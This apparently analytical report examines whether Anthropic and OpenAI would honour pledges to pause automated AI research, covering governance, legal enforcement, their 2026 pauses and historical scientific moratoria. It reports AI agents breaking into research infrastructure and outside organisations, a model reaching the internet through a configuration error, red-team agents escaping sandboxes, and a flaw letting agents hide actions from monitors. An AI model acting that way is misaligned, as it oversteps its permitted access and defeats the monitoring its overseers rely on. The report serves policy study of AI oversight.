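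Directors owe fiduciary duties to act loyally and carefully on behalf of the company and its shareholders. These duties would not force Anthropic's board to reject a costly pause, and it is doubtful that they would force even an ordinary company's board to do so, though this is a common argument.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains that the company must balance profits for investors against developing AI for the benefit of humanity. Delaware's corporation law, under which Anthropic is organised, requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, but it does not assign a weight to any of them.

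Directors satisfy their duties in striking this balance if they inform themselves, have no disqualifying personal interest, and do not reach a decision that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Owning shares in the company is not by itself disqualifying. A board that paused work on an automated researcher because its safety staff could not show that people would remain in control would easily meet this standard. It would probably also meet the standard if it studied the same evidence and decided to continue because it thought a careless rival would otherwise build one first.

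An ordinary company has less freedom to put the public first. The directors of Craigslist, a classified-advertising company, adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect their site's community-minded culture. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck the defence down and held that directors of a for-profit company could not openly aim to avoid maximising its value for shareholders.

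Fiduciary duty does not clearly rule out a pause, because courts normally let directors choose how to make a company valuable and over what period. A board could reasonably decide that a six-month delay was better for shareholders than risking an accident that would destroy the business. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, so its directors would have to justify a pause by the company's long-term interests. That should be possible if the danger is serious.

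Directors can also be sued for ignoring a danger. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The comparison is imperfect because food is heavily regulated, while AI companies have fewer specific safety rules to follow. But a board that refused to hear warnings about its most dangerous model might face a stronger lawsuit than one that listened and paused.

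### Who controls Anthropic

The law leaves the choice to directors, so it matters who appoints them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. The company's seven co-founders jointly control another special share, which lets them choose the other three and gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote either group, so an investment fund could not replace the board for pausing.

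Mowshowitz reports, however, that the founders can overrule the trust with enough support from employees, who are to receive their own class of voting shares. He thinks the trust is good for corporate governance but was not designed for AI safety.

The founders' control protects them from other investors, but they would also lose money if the share price fell. Each holds more than 200 million shares, worth over $16.6 billion at the offer price, so a 5 percent fall would cost each at least $830 million. They generally can't sell for up to a year after the listing, which gives them a reason to avoid bad news, but they would also lose money if an accident hurt the company during that time. Each has an equal say over the founders' share, so if a pause split the trust's directors from the others, the outcome could depend on four people.

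Large investors can still apply pressure without votes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's investors, suppliers, resellers and competitors. Each owned a stake worth over $100 billion at the offer price. They would lose money if a pause lowered Anthropic's value, but they would still collect minimum payments from Anthropic, and Google's own models might gain customers. They would not necessarily oppose a pause, but they could make one expensive because Anthropic depends on them for chips and sales.

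The structure therefore lets Anthropic's leaders pause against investors' wishes, but it does little to make them pause. The day before the shares began trading, about 80 researchers, executives and academics called the company reckless, partly because of its models' growing ability to build new versions of themselves, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). Neither the critics nor the investors who bought the shares had the power to act on that criticism.

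### OpenAI's foundation and its agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025, the same day Altman announced the goal of an automated AI researcher. Its business became a Delaware public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation initially held about 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. The foundation controls the company through its right to appoint and remove all the directors, which does not depend on owning a majority of the shares.

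The attorneys general of Delaware and California had investigated the plan because they supervise charities in their states. To win their acceptance, OpenAI agreed that the company's directors would consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. This goes further than the balancing of interests that Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation. An OpenAI director who opposed a safety pause because it would hurt the share price would be breaking this commitment, but only if the decision had been classified as a safety question. OpenAI could describe a decision to speed up its research as commercial.

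The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, initially led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require safeguards even if a model is below the company's own risk thresholds. The strongest measure named in the undertakings is halting a release. They do not expressly mention halting training or internal use, where an automated researcher would do its work. The committee might be able to demand such a halt as a safeguard, but OpenAI could dispute this.

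Kolter could attend meetings of the company's board, though he was not a member. But most of the foundation's other directors sat on both boards, so largely the same people supervised and ran the company. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board. The company also had to notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance, which makes these arrangements harder to change quietly than a safety framework.

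OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also creates financial pressures. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and had to share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. If a pause delayed AGI, OpenAI would have to share revenue for longer.

A pause by OpenAI's directors would also not necessarily stop Microsoft, a major shareholder that could continue with much of the same knowledge. The agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could pursue AGI on its own and use OpenAI's technology to do so, subject to a limit on computing power well above what leading models then required.

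### Who could sue over a broken pledge

Leaving aside AI-specific laws, few people could sue a company that promised to stop at a threshold and then carried on past it. Those who could would probably have trouble winning.

The general public could not enforce the balance that a public benefit corporation must strike, because under Delaware law directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Shareholders can sue, but only if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a lawsuit far easier to bring, by lowering the required stake from 2 percent of its outstanding shares, worth about $22 billion at the offer price, to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares.

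A shareholder who brought this case would still face the lenient standard that courts apply to directors' decisions. The board could say it had weighed the pledge against the danger from rivals, and a court would be unlikely to substitute its own judgement for the board's. The shareholder would also be suing over a decision that may have made the company more valuable.

Securities law has a similar problem. Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement that cost them money, and buyers in a public offering generally don't have to prove intent. Anthropic did not promise in its prospectus to pause unilaterally. Amodei's message on the first day of trading was more definite, but investors would have to show that it was false or misleading when he made it, and a sincere promise that he later abandoned might not qualify. They would also have no loss to recover if breaking the pledge raised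 the share price. They might have a case if breaking it led to an accident and the price collapsed, but the harm that the pledge was meant to prevent would already have happened.

Outsiders can try other claims. Anthropic already faces a lawsuit from advocacy groups that accuse it and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. That case concerns the models' danger and doesn't depend on a promise to pause. Consumer protection agencies can act against deceptive statements, but they would have to show that the pledge mattered to customers. A business or government whose contract required the company to pause would have a much stronger claim, because it could sue for breach.

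Two attorneys general can hold OpenAI to the undertakings it agreed with them, while Anthropic's policy has no such enforcers. They could object if OpenAI stripped the safety committee of its powers or told directors to put profits ahead of safety. But the undertakings do not make the Preparedness Framework a legal obligation to halt. If the foundation and the company's directors decided in good faith that an automated researcher was below the Critical threshold, the attorneys general would have little basis for overruling them.

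## What happened when companies stopped work in 2026

Hardly anyone can force OpenAI or Anthropic to stop, so the best evidence of whether they would keep a pledge to pause is what they did voluntarily in 2026. The two companies stopped, delayed or withheld work at least eight times that year, and each time the company itself decided when to stop and what would justify starting again.

| Company | What stopped | Trigger | How long |
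|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Its skill at hacking | February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Possible Critical ability at cyberattacks | From 7 August, lifted project by project |
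| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Its models' break-ins during tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A research model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Shelved on 28 September |
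| Anthropic | General release of some advanced models | Safeguards below its own standard | No end date as of 30 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A stricter standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January |

### OpenAI's summer pause

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service its models used to run code during training, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI, the amount of reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work around a more restricted version of the service. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

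Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the pause, along with other research and work on customer products. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, so outsiders had to rely on the company's account of what had stopped.

OpenAI used the time to tighten security and extend its monitoring of models in training. If an alert now suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a very small-scale pledge to pause, but it is better designed than the one in the Preparedness Framework because it has a deadline and the work stops unless somebody can show that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to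 the computing cost of running the monitored models.

### The threshold that slowed Astra

The restrictions on Astra are the closest thing to a test of OpenAI's halt rule. On 6 August, after a few days of internal evaluations, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability at cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required this slowdown. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof.

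But OpenAI never halted Astra's development completely. Some training and evaluations already met the new requirements and went ahead. As of 18 August, a significant number of other projects were still waiting. The company prioritized safety and alignment work when moving projects into the more secure environments.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and, in the same announcement, judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra two days later, four weeks after first suspecting that the model was Critical. OpenAI therefore never officially rated the model Critical while considering its safeguards inadequate. If it handled self-improvement the same way, a "halt" would mean moving research into stricter environments one project at a time, and OpenAI would issue the formal rating once the safeguards were ready.

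Most of the evidence for resuming work came from OpenAI itself. In one experiment, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI had promised to let government agencies and some AI safety organisations test Astra's capabilities, but it did not give them a say in whether work could resume.

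A cyberattack threshold is also easier to manage than a research threshold. OpenAI could isolate Astra from the internet, train it to refuse harmful requests and reserve its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. It could then sell the model without those abilities. With an automated researcher, the dangerous ability is the one the company wants to use itself, so restricting it would remove much of the reason for building the system.

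### Where the computing power went

When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, about 85 percent of the computing power that Astra-class models lost went to other models. OpenAI reported a 59.2 percent fall in GPUs for Astra-class reinforcement learning and a 17.2 percent rise for other models.

A rise of 17.2 percent can offset most of a fall of 59.2 percent only if the other models were already using far more GPUs. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 GPUs for this work. The published percentages imply that Astra-class models had about 25.5 of them and other models about 74.5. Then:

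Astra-class: 25.5 − 15.1 = 10.4

Other models: 74.5 + 12.8 = 87.3

Total: 97.7

Astra lost more than half of its computing power, but the total fell by only about 2 percent.

Pausing work on one model doesn't necessarily slow research much, because researchers usually have more experiments planned than computers to run them on. If they can't use the newest model, they can use the same computers to test a training method on an older one, then apply what they learn when the restriction ends. Some work will suffer, because certain behaviours appear only in the most capable model and a method that helps a weaker model may not help its successor.

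These figures count GPUs over a single week and don't separate safety research from capability research. An hour of training on an older model may also be worth less to OpenAI than an hour on Astra. The starting point was unusual because most Astra-class reinforcement learning between 20 July and 6 August was meant to test new safety and security measures, so the 59.2 percent fall doesn't measure how much ordinary Astra research stopped.

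The July shutdown had a much larger effect on the total. OpenAI closed a service that many training runs shared, so researchers could not avoid the restriction by switching models. A company that wanted to slow all its research would do better to restrict something every project needs than to restrict a single model.

### The September pause and a shelved release

On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and this time it also stopped running its frontier models internally. This pause is the most relevant of OpenAI's to AI research automation, because researchers temporarily lost the use of their best models as well as the chance to improve them. They may have switched to weaker models, as they did in August.

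Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents found ways to "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". They did so partly through previously unknown flaws in open-source software. The company fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. The flaws show that the pause served a practical purpose, but also that OpenAI had been training powerful models in environments they could have escaped from.

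OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published results from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had done earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released models, but they had not verified this. The end of the pause was easy to miss. According to the Greek site Infocom, TechCrunch reported at the end of November that it had asked OpenAI whether the pause was still going on.

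While training was paused, OpenAI also shelved a release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers, as the company weighed the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. A withheld release is easier to check than a paused training run, because customers can see that the model has not come out. But OpenAI kept developing the series and had GPT-6.2 Astra ready by 17 November, seven weeks later.

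### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay was in releasing a model, Mythos Preview. In April, it gave the model only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to take this approach with a new model. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches). The delay didn't prevent Anthropic from using the model in its own research.

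In the summer, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Like OpenAI, it stopped only the activities that had gone wrong or might go wrong, and continued the rest of its programme.

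The pretraining delay is different because Anthropic says no incident prompted it. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The main purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. It also plans to move more research into similar clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets. A company concerned only about its competitors would also want much of this.

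Amodei said the delay would continue if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its internal use of one model while it continued testing.

Outsiders still cannot check most of this, although that may be changing. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. An evaluator with that access should be able to tell whether a large pretraining run has started, but Anthropic would still decide whether to start it.

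### How much the stops cost

There are good reasons to take these stops seriously. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later described the September pause as a competitive sacrifice. According to Amodei, American companies in the industry are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic's six-week delay would be half of a three-month lead. These are the companies' own accounts, but delaying runs and transferring staff would be a large sacrifice to make just for a good impression.

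Anthropic nevertheless lost little from the delay, because it continued smaller research projects and can use any improvements they produce by January in the postponed model. That model may arrive six weeks late and still be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. OpenAI made a similar substitution in August, but it moved the work to another model instead of a later date.

The companies also kept releasing new products. OpenAI released Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its 5.2 models on 9 November. The stops did not interrupt the growth of AI research automation for long. By November, OpenAI's agents were running for nearly twice as long per researcher as in mid-August, despite the pause in between.

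WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Still, it is hard to argue from the rise that the market would punish a company for stopping for six weeks.

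The pauses show that OpenAI and Anthropic will accept several weeks of delay to fix problems they can identify. They are much weaker evidence that either company would accept a delay of unknown length. Every training pause in the table either ended within about six weeks or had a planned restart date, and during each one the company had practical work to do, such as closing security holes.

### No stop for automated research

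None of the eight stops resulted from a threshold on AI research automation. Only the Astra restrictions followed from any capability threshold, and that one concerned cyberattacks. OpenAI said in August that rapid research progress inside the company had made its work on safeguards more urgent, but it did not say that this progress had crossed a threshold.

The companies had two opportunities to stop work because of research automation. Anthropic declared its threshold for accelerated research met on 10 November, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement a week later. Neither company's rules required a halt, and OpenAI released its model. Anthropic had delayed pretraining before its declaration, and Amodei later attributed the delay to security and alignment. The company may also have considered how quickly its research was accelerating, since a higher standard makes more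 sense if the next model will be much more capable.

The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced on 30 November comes closest to the promised pause, because it restricts the use of new models for capability research. But it applies whenever a model advances the frontier, whether or not research automation has crossed a threshold. Anthropic also had not yet shown what it would do when waiting became expensive.

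In the earlier inequality, a break-in raises H, the harm a company avoids by stopping, because another break-in could bring lawsuits, lost customers and stolen technology. A break-in also makes the problem hard to hide. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. By contrast, if a company crossed a threshold for automated research, the first sign might be that its experiments were going unusually well. There would be no outside victim to report it, and the people most likely to notice would also have the most to gain from continuing.

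## Earlier cases of researchers holding back work they were doing

No AI company has yet stopped its research because it was going too well. Scientists in other fields have faced a similar choice, and several groups held back work they wanted to do. The useful precedents are those in which the people promising restraint were close to the capability themselves, because otherwise they had no work of their own to give up.

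### Fission results, 1939–1940

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow and make a bomb possible. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep any such finding to themselves. Only two groups were then making the decisive measurement. One was at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard worked with Enrico Fermi, and the other was Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris.

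The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that the plan came close to working. Fermi first responded "Nuts!" but agreed to go along with the majority. Columbia asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers, two leading British physicists promised support, and a laboratory in Washington agreed to withhold future results. Szilard and his friends had also considered what authors would lose, so scientists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, and the cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts.

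Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Neither Fermi nor Niels Bohr had written to him in support of it. If others published first, his team might also struggle to raise money for developing nuclear power. An American news release further weakened the case for holding back by wrongly implying that the Washington laboratory had already announced his result. In April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and Columbia released its own papers. The French estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

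A second attempt to keep results secret succeeded in 1940. Szilard withheld his calculations for a nuclear reactor. A senior colleague at Columbia asked Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

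In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American laboratories published on fission, without government help. Breit promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. France was falling to Germany, so few physicists still needed persuading, an advantage Szilard had lacked a year earlier.

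American physicists kept their results secret and went on to build the bomb. Neither attempt at secrecy was meant to slow the research, so the embargo is a precedent for withholding information, which a company can do without slowing its work.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

Biologists went further in 1974 and stopped certain experiments. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of work. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

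Several of the 11 signers led this research, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had already made bacterial DNA carrying antibiotic resistance. The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they left most of the field free to continue. The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. To meet these conditions, the signers asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

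Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. No breach came to light, but nobody inspected the laboratories, so one may have gone undetected. Still, scientists had little reason to cheat, because they earn credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed it.

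The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. Time's *Doomsday* put attendance at 134 scientists. They replaced the general deferral with provisional rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and still ruled out the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the NIH issued similar guidelines, with four levels of laboratory containment and weakened bacteria for riskier work. The guidelines bound researchers funded by the NIH, but private companies could choose whether to comply. The NIH later relaxed the rules as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than scientists had feared.

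The signers had little money at stake when they wrote the letter, but this changed quickly. Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. A moratorium might have been much harder to agree on two years later.

### Bird flu, 2012–2017

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. On 20 December, the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that could let others reproduce the viruses, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). A month later, the two teams and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in *Pause on avian flu transmission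 research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012), which had 39 signatories. The pause covered work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and experiments on live viruses that already spread between ferrets, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012).

The pause lasted about a year, partly because countries disagreed about how secure the laboratories had to be. Dutch advisers accepted an enhanced version of the second-highest biosafety level, while Canada required the highest. By October 2012 the lead researchers wanted to resume. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) pointed to the safety reviews that experts had completed. The researchers declared the pause over in January 2013, arguing in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*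 that a transmissible virus might emerge in nature anyway, so the benefits of studying one outweighed the risks. They could have made the same argument before the pause began. The pause gave governments time to write rules, but the researchers themselves decided when to end it.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a special review process for such proposals. It could last three times as long as the earlier voluntary pause because researchers could not end it themselves, but it did not apply to laboratories with other funding.

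### A pause between rivals, 1958–1961

The scientists in these cases mostly trusted one another, so the moratorium on nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union is a better guide to what happens when each side fears that the other will gain by cheating.

On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered to stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. The Americans were about to start their own series. The prospect of a pause gave both sides a reason to hurry. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) describes how President Eisenhower had the American series enlarged in case a pause followed. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October, then two more in early November, after the agreed start of the pause. Eisenhower chose to overlook those two.

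The pause was supposed to allow time to negotiate a permanent ban. American officials expected seismographs to catch cheating with few or no inspections. Analysis of their last underground tests then suggested that seismographs could reliably detect explosions only above about 20 kilotons, instead of 5. The Americans wanted many more inspections as a result, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three a year. The Soviets feared that inspectors would discover how far they had exaggerated their stock of deliverable weapons, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Anthropic's redaction of METR's report raises a similar problem.

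The moratorium held after it formally expired at the end of 1959. In April 1961, American intelligence still thought the Soviets had probably not cheated, because being caught would have done them too much political damage. But fear of future cheating weakened support for the moratorium. In May, a White House official wrote that the main military argument for testing was the growing risk of secret Soviet tests, more than anything America would learn from its own. Tension over Berlin made both sides less patient. On 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later, so it must have prepared during the moratorium. The United States resumed two weeks after that, with a hastily assembled series of tests that produced little useful science.

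McDonnell concludes that such agreements last when neither side expects the other to gain an advantage, leaders think about the long term, and cheating is hard to hide. All three conditions had weakened by 1961. The 1963 treaty was narrower. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them more easily, but both powers continued to test underground.

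### A norm that did not reach an outsider

Heritable genome editing changes DNA in embryos, eggs or sperm, so a child can pass the changes on. Researchers discussed it at a summit in Washington in December 2015. The organising committee included Berg and Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Jennifer Doudna, who had helped to develop the editing method CRISPR. In *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), the committee concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" about the particular use. Laboratory research could continue, provided nobody used the edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The committee left regulation to individual countries.

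In November 2018, just before the Second International Summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) referred to the earlier norm, but He Jiankui had never promised to follow it. A Chinese court sent him to prison in 2019, after the children had been born.

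The norm against producing edited babies may have restrained many others. Most of the people who wrote it were not trying to produce such babies, so the case hardly tested their own self-control. It does show that even a nearly universal norm can achieve little when one person has the skill to ignore it and a single breach cannot be undone.

### Mirror life

The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of life's molecules have a left- or right-handed form, and mirror bacteria would use the reverse of the usual one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape immune defences and natural predators and spread uncontrollably. Some of these scientists had wanted to make them. The biochemist Kate Adamala had worked toward mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*,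 and the group included recipients of a 2019 US grant of $3 million to build them, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have also said they will not pay for such work.

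These scientists gave up a real goal, but they estimated that mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away, so nobody had to abandon a nearly finished organism. Work on individual mirror molecules continues because they could make longer-lasting drugs, and some of it also brings mirror bacteria closer. Laboratories have already built enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material, according to a policy brief from United Nations University. Scientists were still debating in 2025 what limits to set, and *Mirror Life* (2025) cites a *Nature* commentary on whether all research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop.

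The scientists who warned about mirror life do not think voluntary restraint will be enough once the technology is within reach. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that American policymakers start work on legislation and treaties now because both take a long time.

### Which pauses held

| Case | Trigger | Duration | Commercial stake | Actors | Verification | Condition for resuming | Outcome |
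|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Possible chain reaction | Weeks | Future nuclear power | Two leading groups and several others | None, but publication was visible | Certainty that publishing would do no harm | Failed when Paris published |
| Fission papers, 1940 | War in Europe | From June 1940 into wartime secrecy | Small | American laboratories and journals | Review before publication | Committee approval | Held, while research continued |
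| Recombinant DNA | Plans for risky experiments | 7 months to Asilomar, 23 to the guidelines | Small at first | Molecular biologists worldwide | None, but publication would reveal a breach | Hazards evaluated or spread prevented | Held until rules replaced it |
| H5N1 | Dispute over two studies | 60 days, extended to about a year | Small | 39 signatories | No inspections | Time for debate and safety rules | Held until researchers ended it |
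| US funding pause | Laboratory accidents | 3 years and 2 months | Small | Federally funded laboratories | Control of grants | New review process | Review replaced it |
| Nuclear tests | Soviet offer | 2 years and 10 months | Small, but a large military stake | Three governments | Seismographs, without agreed inspections | No firm condition after 1959 | Collapsed |
| Heritable genome editing | New editing methods | Nearly 3 years before the known breach | Possible fertility treatments | Any capable laboratory | None | Safety and broad consensus | An outsider ignored it |
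| Mirror life | The scientists' own risk analysis | Since December 2024 | Distant | A few known groups | None | Convincing evidence of safety | Holding, but not yet put to the test |

Where restraint held, researchers usually lost little by waiting. Biologists could work on other experiments in the meantime, and physicists who withheld papers under Breit's scheme could expect credit later. It also helped that someone, such as a journal editor or a funder, controlled a step the researchers could not avoid. The recombinant DNA moratorium had the further advantage of covering a short list of experiments and leading to a meeting whose approximate date was already known. A clear condition for resuming was not enough by itself, since the genome editing norm had two and still did not hold.

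The number of actors matters less than how strongly each is tempted to break a pause. If 100 laboratories each have an independent 1 percent chance of breaking it, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For five companies with an 18 percent chance each, it is 0.82⁵, also about 37 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, as when Fermi saw no reason to keep quiet once Joliot had published.

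These eight cases are not a fair sample, and citing only Asilomar would give a much more encouraging picture. Failed attempts are easy to overlook because they often leave little evidence. Szilard had already proposed a secrecy agreement to British physicists in 1935, and they showed little interest. Some apparent successes may also be undetected failures. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the international ban of the 1970s, and for years an observer might have thought it had given them up.

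### How AI companies differ

None of these scientists had to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power or justify a delay to shareholders. They also faced a more direct personal risk, since a biologist who made a dangerous germ could be the first to catch it. Their promises to stop were more credible because they had less to gain by continuing and more to fear.

An AI company can also profit from an automated researcher that it never announces, whereas a biologist in 1974 gained little from a secret result. A company that finances its own research doesn't need a journal to accept its work or a public funder to pay for it, so nobody inside the company has the role of the people who could hold up a paper or a grant in the earlier cases.

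The dangerous work was also easier to describe in biology than it is in AI. Berg and his colleagues could list the kinds of DNA that laboratories should not combine and leave the rest of the field alone. AI research automation emerges gradually from coding, debugging and running experiments, which are ordinary work at every AI company. A ban that exempted this work might not slow automation.

The biggest difference may be how much a rival gains during the pause. A laboratory that secretly broke the recombinant DNA moratorium would have been a few experiments ahead, while an AI company that automates its research can use that automation to speed up all its later work. Suppose two companies start level, and one stops for six months while the other works at twice the normal pace. When the first resumes, the second will be a year's normal progress ahead, and its lead will keep growing until the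 first has automated its own research.

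## Proposals for companies to stop together

A company that pauses doesn't have to fall behind if its rivals pause too, so several 2026 proposals replaced "we will stop" with "we will stop if the others do". This condition could allow a pause that no company would risk alone, but it also means that no company breaks its promise if none of them stops.

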